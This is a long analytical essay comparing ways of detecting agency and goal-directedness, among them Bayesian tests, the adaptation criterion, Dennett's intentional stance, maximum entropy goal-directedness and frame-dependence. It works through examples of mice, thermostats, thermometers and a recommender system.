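Calculating the best actions for every goal also becomes difficult outside a small maze. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. They propose comparing how likely a policy is to arise from two procedures. One draws random rewards and finds a nearly optimal policy for them, and the other draws a policy at random. In one experiment they generated 10,000 small decision problems, found optimal policies for half and random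 policies for the rest, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed where it was, which optimal policies did less. But this method compares goal-directed behavior with random behavior, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with simple rules, which is a harder test for something that runs in circles to pass.

### Two criticisms, tried out on the mouse

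Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of the Bayesian test. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, as when it makes a single choice between two options, every policy already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it. The test also relies only on a system's actual behaviour, so it may classify something as an agent because that behaviour happens to be optimal, as with the rock that blocks the pipe.

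One can check the first criticism by applying the maze formulas to the mouse on the ice. Neither paper reports this calculation. The mouse has two possible moves instead of four, and the only candidate goal is cheese. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse goes right in all *T* runs. The agent formula gives 1/(*T* + 1), and so does the device formula, with one situation and two moves. The odds therefore stay even, however many runs there are.

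The agent and device hypotheses score equally whatever the mouse does. If it goes right in *k* of the *T* runs, both formulas give 1/[(*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *k*)]. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, because the average over error rates includes an agent that is wrong every time. The first criticism is therefore correct for a mouse in an unchanging world.

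Now suppose the cheese moves to the left after the fifth of ten runs. If a device can detect which side the cheese is on, the observer has to learn the device's response to each side separately.

| Ten runs | Agent | Device that can't see the cheese | Device that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese stays, mouse always goes right | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Cheese moves after run 5, mouse follows at once | 1/11 | 1/2772 | 1/36 |
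| Cheese moves after run 5, mouse follows from run 8 | 1/495 | 1/1320 | 1/360 |

If the mouse follows the cheese at once, the odds favour an agent by 252 to 1 over a device that can't see the cheese, and by 36 to 11 over one that can. The mouse still has only two possible moves, so the even odds in the first row depended on the world staying the same as well as on the small number of behaviours.

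The evidence gets stronger as more conditions change. Suppose the experimenter tries all four combinations of a normal or reversed floor and cheese on the right or left, with five runs each, and the mouse always makes the better choice. If the mouse is a device that detects both the floor and the cheese, the probability of these results is 1/1296, because the observer has to learn four separate responses. If it is an agent, the probability is 1/21, because one goal predicts all four responses. The odds in favour of the agent are therefore about 62 to 1.

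In the last row of the table, the mouse needs two runs to discover that the cheese has moved. The formula counts these runs as mistakes, and the odds are now 11 to 8 in favour of the device that can see the cheese. This penalises the mouse even though it learned quickly, because the simplified agents in the maze always know where the balloons are. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues also allows agents that start with an imperfect model of their environment and learn from experience. If the mouse is treated as such an agent, going right in runs 6 and 7 could be the best choice given what it knew.

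### The rock and the class of devices

To illustrate the second criticism, suppose the rock's output is its size, which could take any of four values, only one of which blocks the pipe. An observer finds that the rock is the blocking size on each of ten days. If blocking the pipe is the only candidate goal, the maze formulas give these observations a probability of 1/11 if the rock is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device. The test therefore favors classifying the rock as an agent by 26 to 1, a misclassification Kenton and colleagues warned about.

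The device hypothesis does badly because its formula doesn't include the fact that rocks stay the same size, so the observer has to learn this day by day. The goal hypothesis implies a constant size from the start. An observer who knows something about rocks could put half of the weight on the device hypothesis into rules under which the size never changes, with each of the four sizes equally likely. The observed sizes then have a probability of slightly more than 1/8 under the device hypothesis, and the odds favour it by about 11 to 8. Better knowledge of devices prevents the error in this case, but the odds are still close because, while the pipe stays the same, a rock that happens to fit looks much like a rock that would change its size to fit.

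### When the two tests agree

A change in what the system's actions achieve separates the two descriptions much more clearly. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on for ten cold readings and off for ten warm ones. These responses have probability 1/121 if the thermostat is a device that responds to temperature and 1/21 if it is an agent that wants a comfortable room, so the odds favour an agent by about 6 to 1. Then an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools, and the thermostat applies its old rule to ten more readings of each kind. For an agent that wants a comfortable room, all 20 new responses are mistakes. Over all 40 readings, the odds favour a device by about 13 billion to 1.

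The Bayesian test can also detect what the second condition for a terminal edge excludes, a response that continues when it achieves nothing. Suppose the mouse on the conveyor belt still turns towards the cheese in each of ten runs, five with the cheese on each side. Neither direction is better than the other, so the agent description gives each turn a probability of 1/2 and the whole record 1/1024. The description of a device that can see the cheese gives the record 1/36, so the odds favour a device by 28 to 1. Before the experimenter installed the belt, the same behaviour favoured an agent by 36 to 11.

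The two tests therefore tend to agree if the record covers a change in the consequences of actions, the system has had time to respond, and the observer has included the right goal and reasonable devices. Adaptation then makes the agent description better, because a goal predicts the new behaviour, while a fixed rule predicts that the old behaviour will continue.

The Bayesian test and the adaptation criterion can disagree when nothing relevant changes. The Go network's moves can be predicted far more simply from the goal of winning than from a list of its weights. The Bayesian test counts this as strong evidence of agency, although the frozen network can't adapt. This verdict is the more useful one for someone who has to play the network tomorrow under the usual rules, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know what the network would do under new rules.

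They can also disagree if the system's goal isn't on the observer's list. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) cites work by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues on agents that try to keep a wide range of actions and states open. These agents can perform as well as ones that maximise reward, but their behaviour varies much more. In a maze where four balloons are the only candidate goals, such an agent would probably look like a poor agent or an irregular device.

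### When nobody can intervene

An observer who can't change the world can sometimes wait for it to change by itself. For example, a firm's customers may become more sensitive to price during a recession, and the observer can check whether the firm's prices then change as profit maximisation would require. The Bayesian test can use such a record directly. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, assume experimental data and leave discovering agents from observation alone to future work.

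Natural changes are weaker evidence because several things often change together. In a recession, the firm's costs may fall as well. If it always charges its costs plus 20 percent, it will lower its prices just when a firm that adapts to its customers would. An observer who left the fixed markup out of the device mixture may wrongly conclude that the firm adapted. An experimenter could avoid this by changing how customers respond to prices while keeping costs the same.

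The test also requires more than a record of behaviour. To say which moves were best, the observer must know what the other moves would have achieved, including moves the system never made. The map of a maze or the rules of Go provide this information, but for a recommender, the observer would need to know how users would have reacted to posts they never saw. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* has the same requirement, and the paper says that it can't be computed from observational data alone, because one must be able to run other policies in the environment. The observer doesn't need control over the system itself. A log of a Go program's games, together with the rules, may be enough even if the owner won't let anyone retrain the program.

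A record also can't show what a system would have done if nothing had prevented it. As *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out, a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency because the body can't carry out its intended actions. A caged animal that sits still all day may look like a very simple device.

Even a long and varied record may leave several goals possible. In the training levels of the coin game, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same moves. If the observer gives these goals equal weight at the start, they will remain equally likely however many levels the program plays, although the test will show that it is probably an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that interventions might distinguish true goals, which continue to predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious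 ones that only fit the behaviour observed so far. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes using interventions to tell systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one. The Bayesian test can help the observer choose an intervention by showing which goals are still equally likely. Here the observer should ask someone with access to the game to move the coin.

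## The intentional stance and its formal versions

The Bayesian test is a quantitative version of a view that Dennett had defended since the 1970s. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the design stance, one assumes that it works as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

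Dennett calls something an intentional system if this strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. People easily meet this standard. In chess, for example, the rules usually allow many moves, but perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and a competent player will probably choose one of those. The strategy even works a little for lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

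Even if lightning qualifies to some extent, not everything does. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking, which doesn't count because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

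The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection. Suppose Martians knew enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without thinking of the broker as wanting anything. People might then be believers only to observers who need a shortcut. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these movements have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but its success or failure is "perfectly objective".

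### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett uses a picture of 900 dots in ten rows to explain what makes a pattern real. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a printer has added some random errors, one can still say "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, ...", which is shorter than the full list as long as the exceptions are few. For Dennett, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

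Two patterns can be real in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated pattern with few exceptions. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones can calculate faster and place more bets. If both get rich, Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong. By the same reasoning, two observers could attribute different goals to one animal and both be right.

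The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern seen in behaviour also appears, more clearly, as structures in the brain. Dennett argues instead that many small processes, none of which looks like a belief, can produce orderly behaviour if selection has preserved them because their combined effect is sensible.

Even so, Dennett thinks that what is inside a system matters. A thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, but they are hardly about heat, because the same device with a different sensor and switch could control the water level in a tank. Suppose engineers let it see people shivering, infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. The more such abilities they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do, until it makes sense to say it has beliefs about the room it heats.

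*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that distinguishes animals from simple thermostats more sharply. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat's switching has a single physical explanation, so by this condition we don't need to mention what the thermostat wants.

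### A lookup table that plays well

Kenton and colleagues write that their definition may be read as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it, depending on how one interprets the stance. The stance depends on which description best predicts a system's behaviour, while the criterion depends on what causes the system's policy. The two usually agree, because a system that adjusts to the consequences of its actions is easy to predict from its goal. They can differ for a system that plays a game well by looking up its moves in a fixed table.

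Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four can do so again on every later turn, and so wins. A machine plays from a printed table with 21 lines, one for each number of counters that may be left. Each line gives the move that leaves a multiple of four, or a move of one counter if that isn't possible. If the machine goes first, it always wins. An observer who has never seen the table, but assumes that the machine wants the last counter, can predict 16 of the 21 lines. In the other five, no move is better than another against a good opponent. The observer therefore learns something new by taking the intentional stance toward the machine, which wasn't the case with the lectern.

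Then someone crosses two wires, so that "one" removes three counters and "three" removes one. A player who wanted the last counter would notice and start saying "three" to remove one. The machine still opens with "one", which now leaves 18 counters. Its opponent takes two and goes on to win, and the machine loses the next game the same way. By the adaptation criterion the machine is not an agent, although the intentional stance predicted its moves well until the rewiring.

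Dennett's definition doesn't specify under what conditions the predictions must succeed. If they only have to succeed in ordinary games, the machine is an intentional system and the criterion is a rival to the stance. If they must also succeed after the wires are crossed, the machine fails both tests, and the criterion elaborates on something we already predict of rational agents when we take the stance. Dennett's remarks about richer systems favour the second reading. Dennett writes that if the environment of such a system changes, "it will notice, in effect", and move into a state that works in the new conditions.

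The stance and the criterion still differ on that reading. Filling in the table with random legal moves would produce a perfect one about once in 9.6 million attempts. The stance would predict that table's moves just as accurately as it would predict the moves of a table an expert wrote. The criterion distinguishes the two tables once we include how they were made, just as it distinguishes the rock that the plumber chose from the one that fitted the pipe by accident. This difference is irrelevant to the stance because it doesn't affect any future game.

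### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns the intentional stance into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain utility than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, the observer first chooses a candidate utility, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer then finds the most random policy that achieves exactly that average. These policies assume nothing about the system except how well it does. Including all levels of success means that a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. Finally, the observer finds which of these policies best predicts the system's actual decisions and compares it with random guessing:

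MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max over π′ of E<sub>π</sub>[ sum over decisions *D* of ( ln π′(*D* | observations) − ln(1/*m*) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the most random policies, *m* is the number of options for each decision, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what happens when the system follows π. For a single decision, the most random policies choose each option *d* with a probability proportional to

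exp(*β* × expected utility of *d*)

If *β* is zero, the choice is random. As *β* grows, the policy chooses the best option more reliably. If *β* is negative, the policy favours the worst option.

Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there 80 percent of the time. The best prediction comes from *β* = ln 2, which also gives a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

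The score also measures evidence. If the first mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 runs, this record is about 47 times as probable under the best prediction as under coin tossing. Dividing the natural logarithm of 47 by the 20 runs gives the score, 0.19.

If the observer doesn't know what the system might want, a computer can search a class of utilities for the one with the highest score. The paper tests both versions in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it a square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

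In one experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size against both the actual reward and the best utility that a small neural network could find.

| Length of the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
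| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores are higher than the mouse's because they add up many decisions. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts this policy better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the network found a utility that scored lower than the actual reward, because such a search can settle on an answer that isn't the best.

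In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random. Its score for the actual reward was only 2.4 when it moved randomly 10 percent of the time, and 0.2 when it did so half the time. The first drop seems too steep for an agent that chooses the best move nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that MEG models agents as avoiding serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to take it towards the cliff as anywhere else. The best utility the network found still gave scores of 26.1 and 2.9.

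### What the score can't distinguish

MEG has the advantage over the adaptation criterion of measuring goal-directedness in degrees, and it can do so without changing the world or the policy. It also doesn't require separating mechanisms from object-level variables. MEG treats the utility as the observer's hypothesis about the system, which is closer to Dennett's view, whereas Algorithm 1 needs a variable in the world that the experimenter can change.

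The drawback is that MEG can miss what the adaptation criterion tests. Suppose an observer scores the thermostat one reading at a time, using a candidate utility that is highest when the room is near 20 degrees. The thermostat always chooses the better of its two options, so it scores 0.69. After the electrician rewires the heater, the thermostat always chooses the worse option. A policy with a negative *β* predicts this just as well, so the score is still 0.69.

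*Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, but leaves this extension to future work. The thermostat's score would then go from 0.69 to −0.69. The woman in the shower would also have a negative score for the first few mornings after the plumber's visit, and a positive one again once she learned. An observer who measures the score before and after the consequences of actions change could therefore combine the two approaches.

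MEG also doesn't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The paper proves that if a decision affects a goal only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. The mouse on the ice therefore seems to want the right-hand square at least as much as the cheese. The test for terminal edges avoids this mistake when the cheese is in the model. The theorem is also useful in practice, because an agent with a goal for next week usually has to bring something about tomorrow, so the observer can find evidence of goal-directedness without waiting a week.

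### As-if agency

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and others study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent. They leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist imagines an environment for it, with a success signal that the system can't see. If the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in that environment, the theorist may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there.

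The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one. We can say that the machine with the table wants the last counter and believes that "one" removes one counter. We can still say this after someone crosses the wires, because the machine's responses haven't changed and its belief about the wires is now false. We can equally say that the machine believes any departure from the table would make success impossible.

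Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell which environment it is in. Its choice matters only if it is in Y, so it should take action B even though it is probably in X. An observer who ignored the goal would conclude that the system believed it was in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that one may always attribute beliefs that change as though the system assumed it had not yet succeeded.

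In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo question whether agents and non-agents can "in principle be distinguished" by whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. They direct this doubt at the Bayesian test, partly because they prove that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and set of beliefs.

But in the proof, the lectern's beliefs count as no worse than a chess player's. Dennett rejected the lectern because we made up its beliefs after seeing what it did. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which attributions are better or more natural, and suspect that the answer involves systems' limited memory and computing power. Until they can rank attributions, the doubt applies to tests that check whether a system is optimal for some goal, whatever that goal is, but not to every way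 of finding agents.

The adaptation criterion doesn't depend on whether behaviour is optimal for some goal. The rock in the pipe fails the criterion, whatever beliefs one attributes to it, because its size stays the same when the pipe gets wider. However, the criterion needs a narrower notion of policy than the as-if framework, which counts all learning as part of the policy.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. The interpretation must assign a belief to each internal state. The beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule, and every action must be the best one given the current belief.

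For example, suppose a coin lands on its favoured side 80 percent of the time, and a machine has to bet on which side that is. The machine keeps a number that starts at 0, goes up by 1 after each head and goes down by 1 after each tail. It bets on heads if the number is positive and on tails otherwise. One can interpret the number *k* as odds of 4<sup>*k*</sup> to 1 that the coin favours heads, since each head multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The bets are the best ones for these beliefs, so the interpretation is consistent. If the number couldn't go above 3, the interpretation would be inconsistent, because a head seen when the number was at 3 ought to raise the odds but wouldn't.

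The machine also fits the belief that the coin lands on its favoured side only 60 percent of the time, with odds of 1.5<sup>*k*</sup> to 1. So looking inside excludes some interpretations but may leave more than one. It also doesn't test for adaptation. If the casino started paying those who bet on the wrong side, the machine would bet as before, because it gets no information about its winnings. Biehl and Virgo also note that their definition, unlike that of Kenton and colleagues, doesn't depend on how a system was created.

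### Prediction and mechanism

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object to studying agents from outside. They argue that predicting behaviour with the intentional stance is different from finding the mechanism that produces it, and that only the mechanism explains why an act occurs. They list Kenton and colleagues among the researchers who model agents from outside.

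The objection applies to MEG, which measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour. A goal might predict behaviour without producing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The objection applies less well to the adaptation criterion, which makes a causal claim. If moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, then the cheese's location is part of the reason the mouse has that policy, and an experimenter can find this out without examining the mouse's internal workings.

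But the causal graph doesn't show how the change reaches the policy. The woman in the shower remembers what happened yesterday, while the homeostat steps through random settings until one works, and both get the same kind of arrow. That arrow is enough to decide whether they adapt, but someone who wants to know which changes they could cope with next, or how quickly, has good reason to examine their internal workings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* similarly suggests that reverse engineering a neural network might reveal its goals in a way that holds up under new conditions, though in 2024 it described such methods as still in their infancy.

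Ohmura and colleagues also doubt that interventions can show that a belief causes anything. Nobody can change a person's belief without changing the person's brain, so an experimenter can't tell which change caused the effect. This objection applies to the claim that a mouse's *belief* about the cheese moves its legs, but not to the adaptation criterion, because there the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese and only observes the policy.

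Ohmura and colleagues' own model has two levels. Physical quantities change continuously at the lower level, while a sequence of symbols changes according to its own law at the upper level. The symbols specify an equation that the lower level must satisfy, for example that applying two neural networks in either order gives the same result. Feedback adjusts the networks to reduce any error. When the symbols change, so does the equation, and the system begins to act without an outside prompt. A heating timer that raises the target temperature at seven in the morning works a little like this, although Ohmura and colleagues want the targets to be relations between the system's own parts rather than fixed values such as 20 degrees.

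They argue that the symbols can change independently of the lower level. But any real machine would have to store the symbols in physical parts, so this independence seems to depend on leaving those parts out of the lower level. They also concede that it is unclear how anyone could intervene on such symbols in a brain. And the model doesn't require the symbols to change when the system's actions stop working. The heating timer starts the heater by itself every morning, and would keep doing so after the electrician rewired the heater to cool the house.

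## How the verdict depends on the chosen variables

An experimenter can look for agents only among the variables in her model, and someone else may model the same system with different variables. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, their algorithms label a thermometer a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on the model.

### Three models of a thermometer

A designer draws a blueprint, *B*, and a workshop builds a thermometer, *T*, from it. The variable *C* records whether the thermometer's reading is correct.

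Suppose an experimenter includes all three variables. The designer draws a different blueprint if they learn that the workshop has started to interpret blueprints by a different convention. They also do so if the country switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which changes what counts as a correct reading. Arrows therefore run from both mechanisms to the designer's decision rule. Only the arrow from the temperature scale is terminal, because the designer would have no reason to care how the workshop interprets blueprints if the choice of thermometer had no effect on whether readings were correct. Algorithm 2 labels the blueprint a decision and the correct reading a utility.

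Someone who isn't interested in blueprints might include only *T* and *C*. When the country switches to Celsius, the workshop makes different thermometers, so the thermometer is now the decision. Someone else might leave out *C* and find that the designer adapts the blueprint to the workshop's convention. In that model the thermometer has no effects, so the arrow from its mechanism is terminal and the thermometer is the utility.

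| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*, *T* and *C* | blueprint | correct reading | thermometer |
| *T* and *C* | thermometer | correct reading | none |
| *B* and *T* | blueprint | thermometer | none |

The models with and without the blueprint seem to disagree about whether the thermometer's mechanism depends on the temperature scale. They don't, because "the thermometer's mechanism" means something different in each. In the full model, it is the workshop's rule for turning a blueprint into a thermometer. In the model without the blueprint, it is how often the workshop produces each kind of thermometer overall:

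P(*T* = Celsius) = sum over blueprints *b* of P(*T* = Celsius | *B* = *b*) × P(*B* = *b*)

For example, suppose the workshop follows the blueprint 95 percent of the time and otherwise builds the wrong kind of thermometer. While the designer draws Fahrenheit blueprints, 5 percent of the thermometers are in Celsius. After the country switches to Celsius and the designer follows, 95 percent are in Celsius. The share changes even though the workshop's rule stays the same. An experimenter who leaves out the blueprint sees only the share, and she correctly concludes that it responds to the country's scale.

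The label "utility" also depends on the chosen variables, because it marks the point where the model's explanation of the designer's choices stops. If the designer wants correct readings only because accurate thermometers sell better, adding a variable for sales would make sales the utility and the correct reading a chance variable. Similarly, the mouse seems to want the right-hand square when the model leaves out the cheese.

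Kenton and colleagues state that, in general, if a model omits a decision but includes the variables it directly affects, the algorithms label those variables decisions. If it omits a utility but includes the utility's direct causes, they label those causes utilities. If a model includes only the correct reading, the algorithms find no agent, because no mechanism has another mechanism to respond to.

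The later abstract by Kenton and colleagues reflects this with its condition "given a set of variables".

### One agent or two

In the actor-critic system, where the actor takes the action that the critic rates highest, the choice of variables also changes the number of agents. To see what the test finds, suppose the system recommends posts and its reward is a click. An angry post gives a user extreme opinions 60 percent of the time, and a calm post does so 10 percent of the time. Users with extreme opinions click with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4. An accurate critic then makes these estimates:

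- Angry post: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64
- Calm post: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

The actor therefore shows the angry post. If an experimenter swaps the two posts' effects on opinions, the critic swaps its estimates and the actor shows the calm post. But under Algorithm 1 she must hold every other mechanism fixed while she makes the change. With the critic's estimates held at 0.64 and 0.44, the actor keeps showing the angry post whatever it does to users. So there is an arrow from the posts' effects to the critic's rule and another from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the posts' effects to the actor's rule.

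In the detailed graph by Kenton and colleagues, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(reward − estimate)², which is highest when the estimate equals the reward. The algorithms find two agents, and neither has clicks as its utility.

Christiano's diagram contains the same variables but labels only the critic as a decision maker. The critic influences the choice of post only by shaping the actor's rule, which is a mechanism, and the diagram doesn't show mechanisms. The diagram therefore has no path from the critic's estimates through users' opinions to the critic's utility. As a result, incentive analysis of the diagram fails to show that the system chooses angry posts because of their effect on users' opinions.

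Kenton and colleagues treat this diagram as a mistake, not as another legitimate way to describe the system. If the actor's utility were the negative of the critic's estimate, the actor would show the calm post, so its choice is a decision too. Relabelling the choice doesn't complete the safety analysis, though, because the existing methods apply to one agent at a time. A version for several agents would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic.

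A coarser graph with only the post, the user's opinions and the click avoids the problem. Because this graph leaves out the critic, the test no longer holds the critic's estimates fixed, and the system's choice of post responds directly when the posts' effects change. The test now finds a single agent whose objective is clicks and which has an incentive to influence opinions.

Roman Leventov, commenting on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, also preferred a single agent after trying to model a textbook version of the algorithm. Leventov would treat the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the actor's choice. The resulting coarse graph works well for predicting which posts users will see. But an engineer who suspects that the critic is overestimating some rewards needs the detailed graph, because the coarse one doesn't show the critic separately.

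### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and 15 other researchers, generalises from such cases, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. Under the paper's definition, based largely on 2009 work by Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. The paper argues that checking any of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

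The paper illustrates the choice of boundary between an agent and its surroundings with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Engineers face the same choice with a learning program that processes its observations through a neural network. They can draw the boundary around the whole network or around only its last few layers, and the program's best policy may depend on which they choose.

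The difficulty with goals is again that any behaviour fits some goal, even the behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. An observer therefore has to say first which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The paper uses the adaptation criterion, a causal test, as evidence to identify the source of an action. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not. The paper also quotes Kenton and colleagues, who write in the 2023 journal version that discovering an agent is "relative to a frame".

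The evidence supports the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that verdicts about agency are relative to the chosen variables. This claim requires cases in which one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. The thermostat, modelled with and without its designers, is such a case, but the thermometer isn't, because every model in the table contains an agent. The evidence doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, since something other than the system could settle that choice. The paper leaves open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and suggests that predictive or explanatory power might be one. It describes its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

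### Relative like velocity, or up to the modeller

Velocity is also relative without being a matter of opinion. On a train moving at 100 kilometres an hour, a passenger who walks forward at 5 relative to the train moves at 105 relative to the ground. The passenger's velocity has one correct value in each frame, and adding or subtracting the train's velocity converts one value into the other.

The thermometer fits this comparison fairly well. Once two experimenters agree on the variables and how to change them, their experiments determine the labels. The experimenters can be wrong about the labels, as Christiano's diagram shows, and they can also predict how the labels will change if they leave out a variable.

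Unlike frames of reference for motion, frames for agency are not all equivalent, because a model with fewer variables usually contains less information. Anyone who knows the train's speed can calculate either of the passenger's speeds from the other, but nobody can recover the designer's role from a model that contains only thermometers and readings.

This gives a modeller some power over the verdict. A company that wanted its recommender to look harmless could submit a model with variables for posts and clicks but none for users' opinions. The test would correctly identify an agent that optimizes for clicks, and an analysis of the model would therefore find no incentive to influence opinions. That verdict would be right for the company's variables, but it wouldn't show whether the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. To find out, a regulator could add the missing variable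 and repeat the experiment.

Whether an agent is present might not depend on the chosen variables, just as whether two trains collide does not depend on the frame of reference. Kenton expected an agent to still be present after modellers merge variables, but the paper by Kenton and colleagues is more cautious, noting that the level of detail "may have an impact on whether agents are discovered".

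The choice of variables can change whether the criterion finds an agent. Suppose two mice each stand on a strip of dry floor, and the cheese is always on the left of one strip and the right of the other. Each mouse goes to its own cheese. If an experimenter permanently swaps the sides, both mice change their policies, but the number of mice that go right is still one. An experimenter who records only that number will see no response and find no agent.

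### What could constrain the choice

Kenton and colleagues give some rules for choosing variables:

- Variables should represent things that matter to the modeller, either as means by which an agent could have influence or for their own sake.
- It should be clear how to measure and change each variable, and likewise each mechanism.
- The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping. If the mouse can stay in the middle square, "left" and "right" are not enough.
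- No value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. A model shouldn't contain both the temperature in Celsius and the temperature in Fahrenheit, for example, because no experiment could change one and hold the other fixed.

Leventov's comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues questions how well these rules work in practice. Leventov considers a mechanism "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can change it and people know about it only by observing the variable it governs. This is a serious problem for the recommender, since it is hard to change how people react to posts. Leventov also thinks the rule against logical overlap is too strict, because a reasoner with limited time may predict better with a slightly inconsistent model than with a consistent one that omits something useful.

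None of these rules clearly excludes the number of mice that go right. A 2024 forum post, *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, explains a further requirement that does. Setting a variable to a given value should have the same effect however it is done. The post's example, from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. One diet might bring someone's total to 200 with 150 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, and another with 120 and 80. Setting total cholesterol to 200 by these two diets will give different results. It is therefore a bad variable for studying heart disease, although it could be a good one for a disease that depends only on the total.

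The number of mice going right has the same defect. If one mouse goes right, both mice can reach their cheese, or neither can. We can reject the variable because its effects are inconsistent, without first deciding whether mice are agents.

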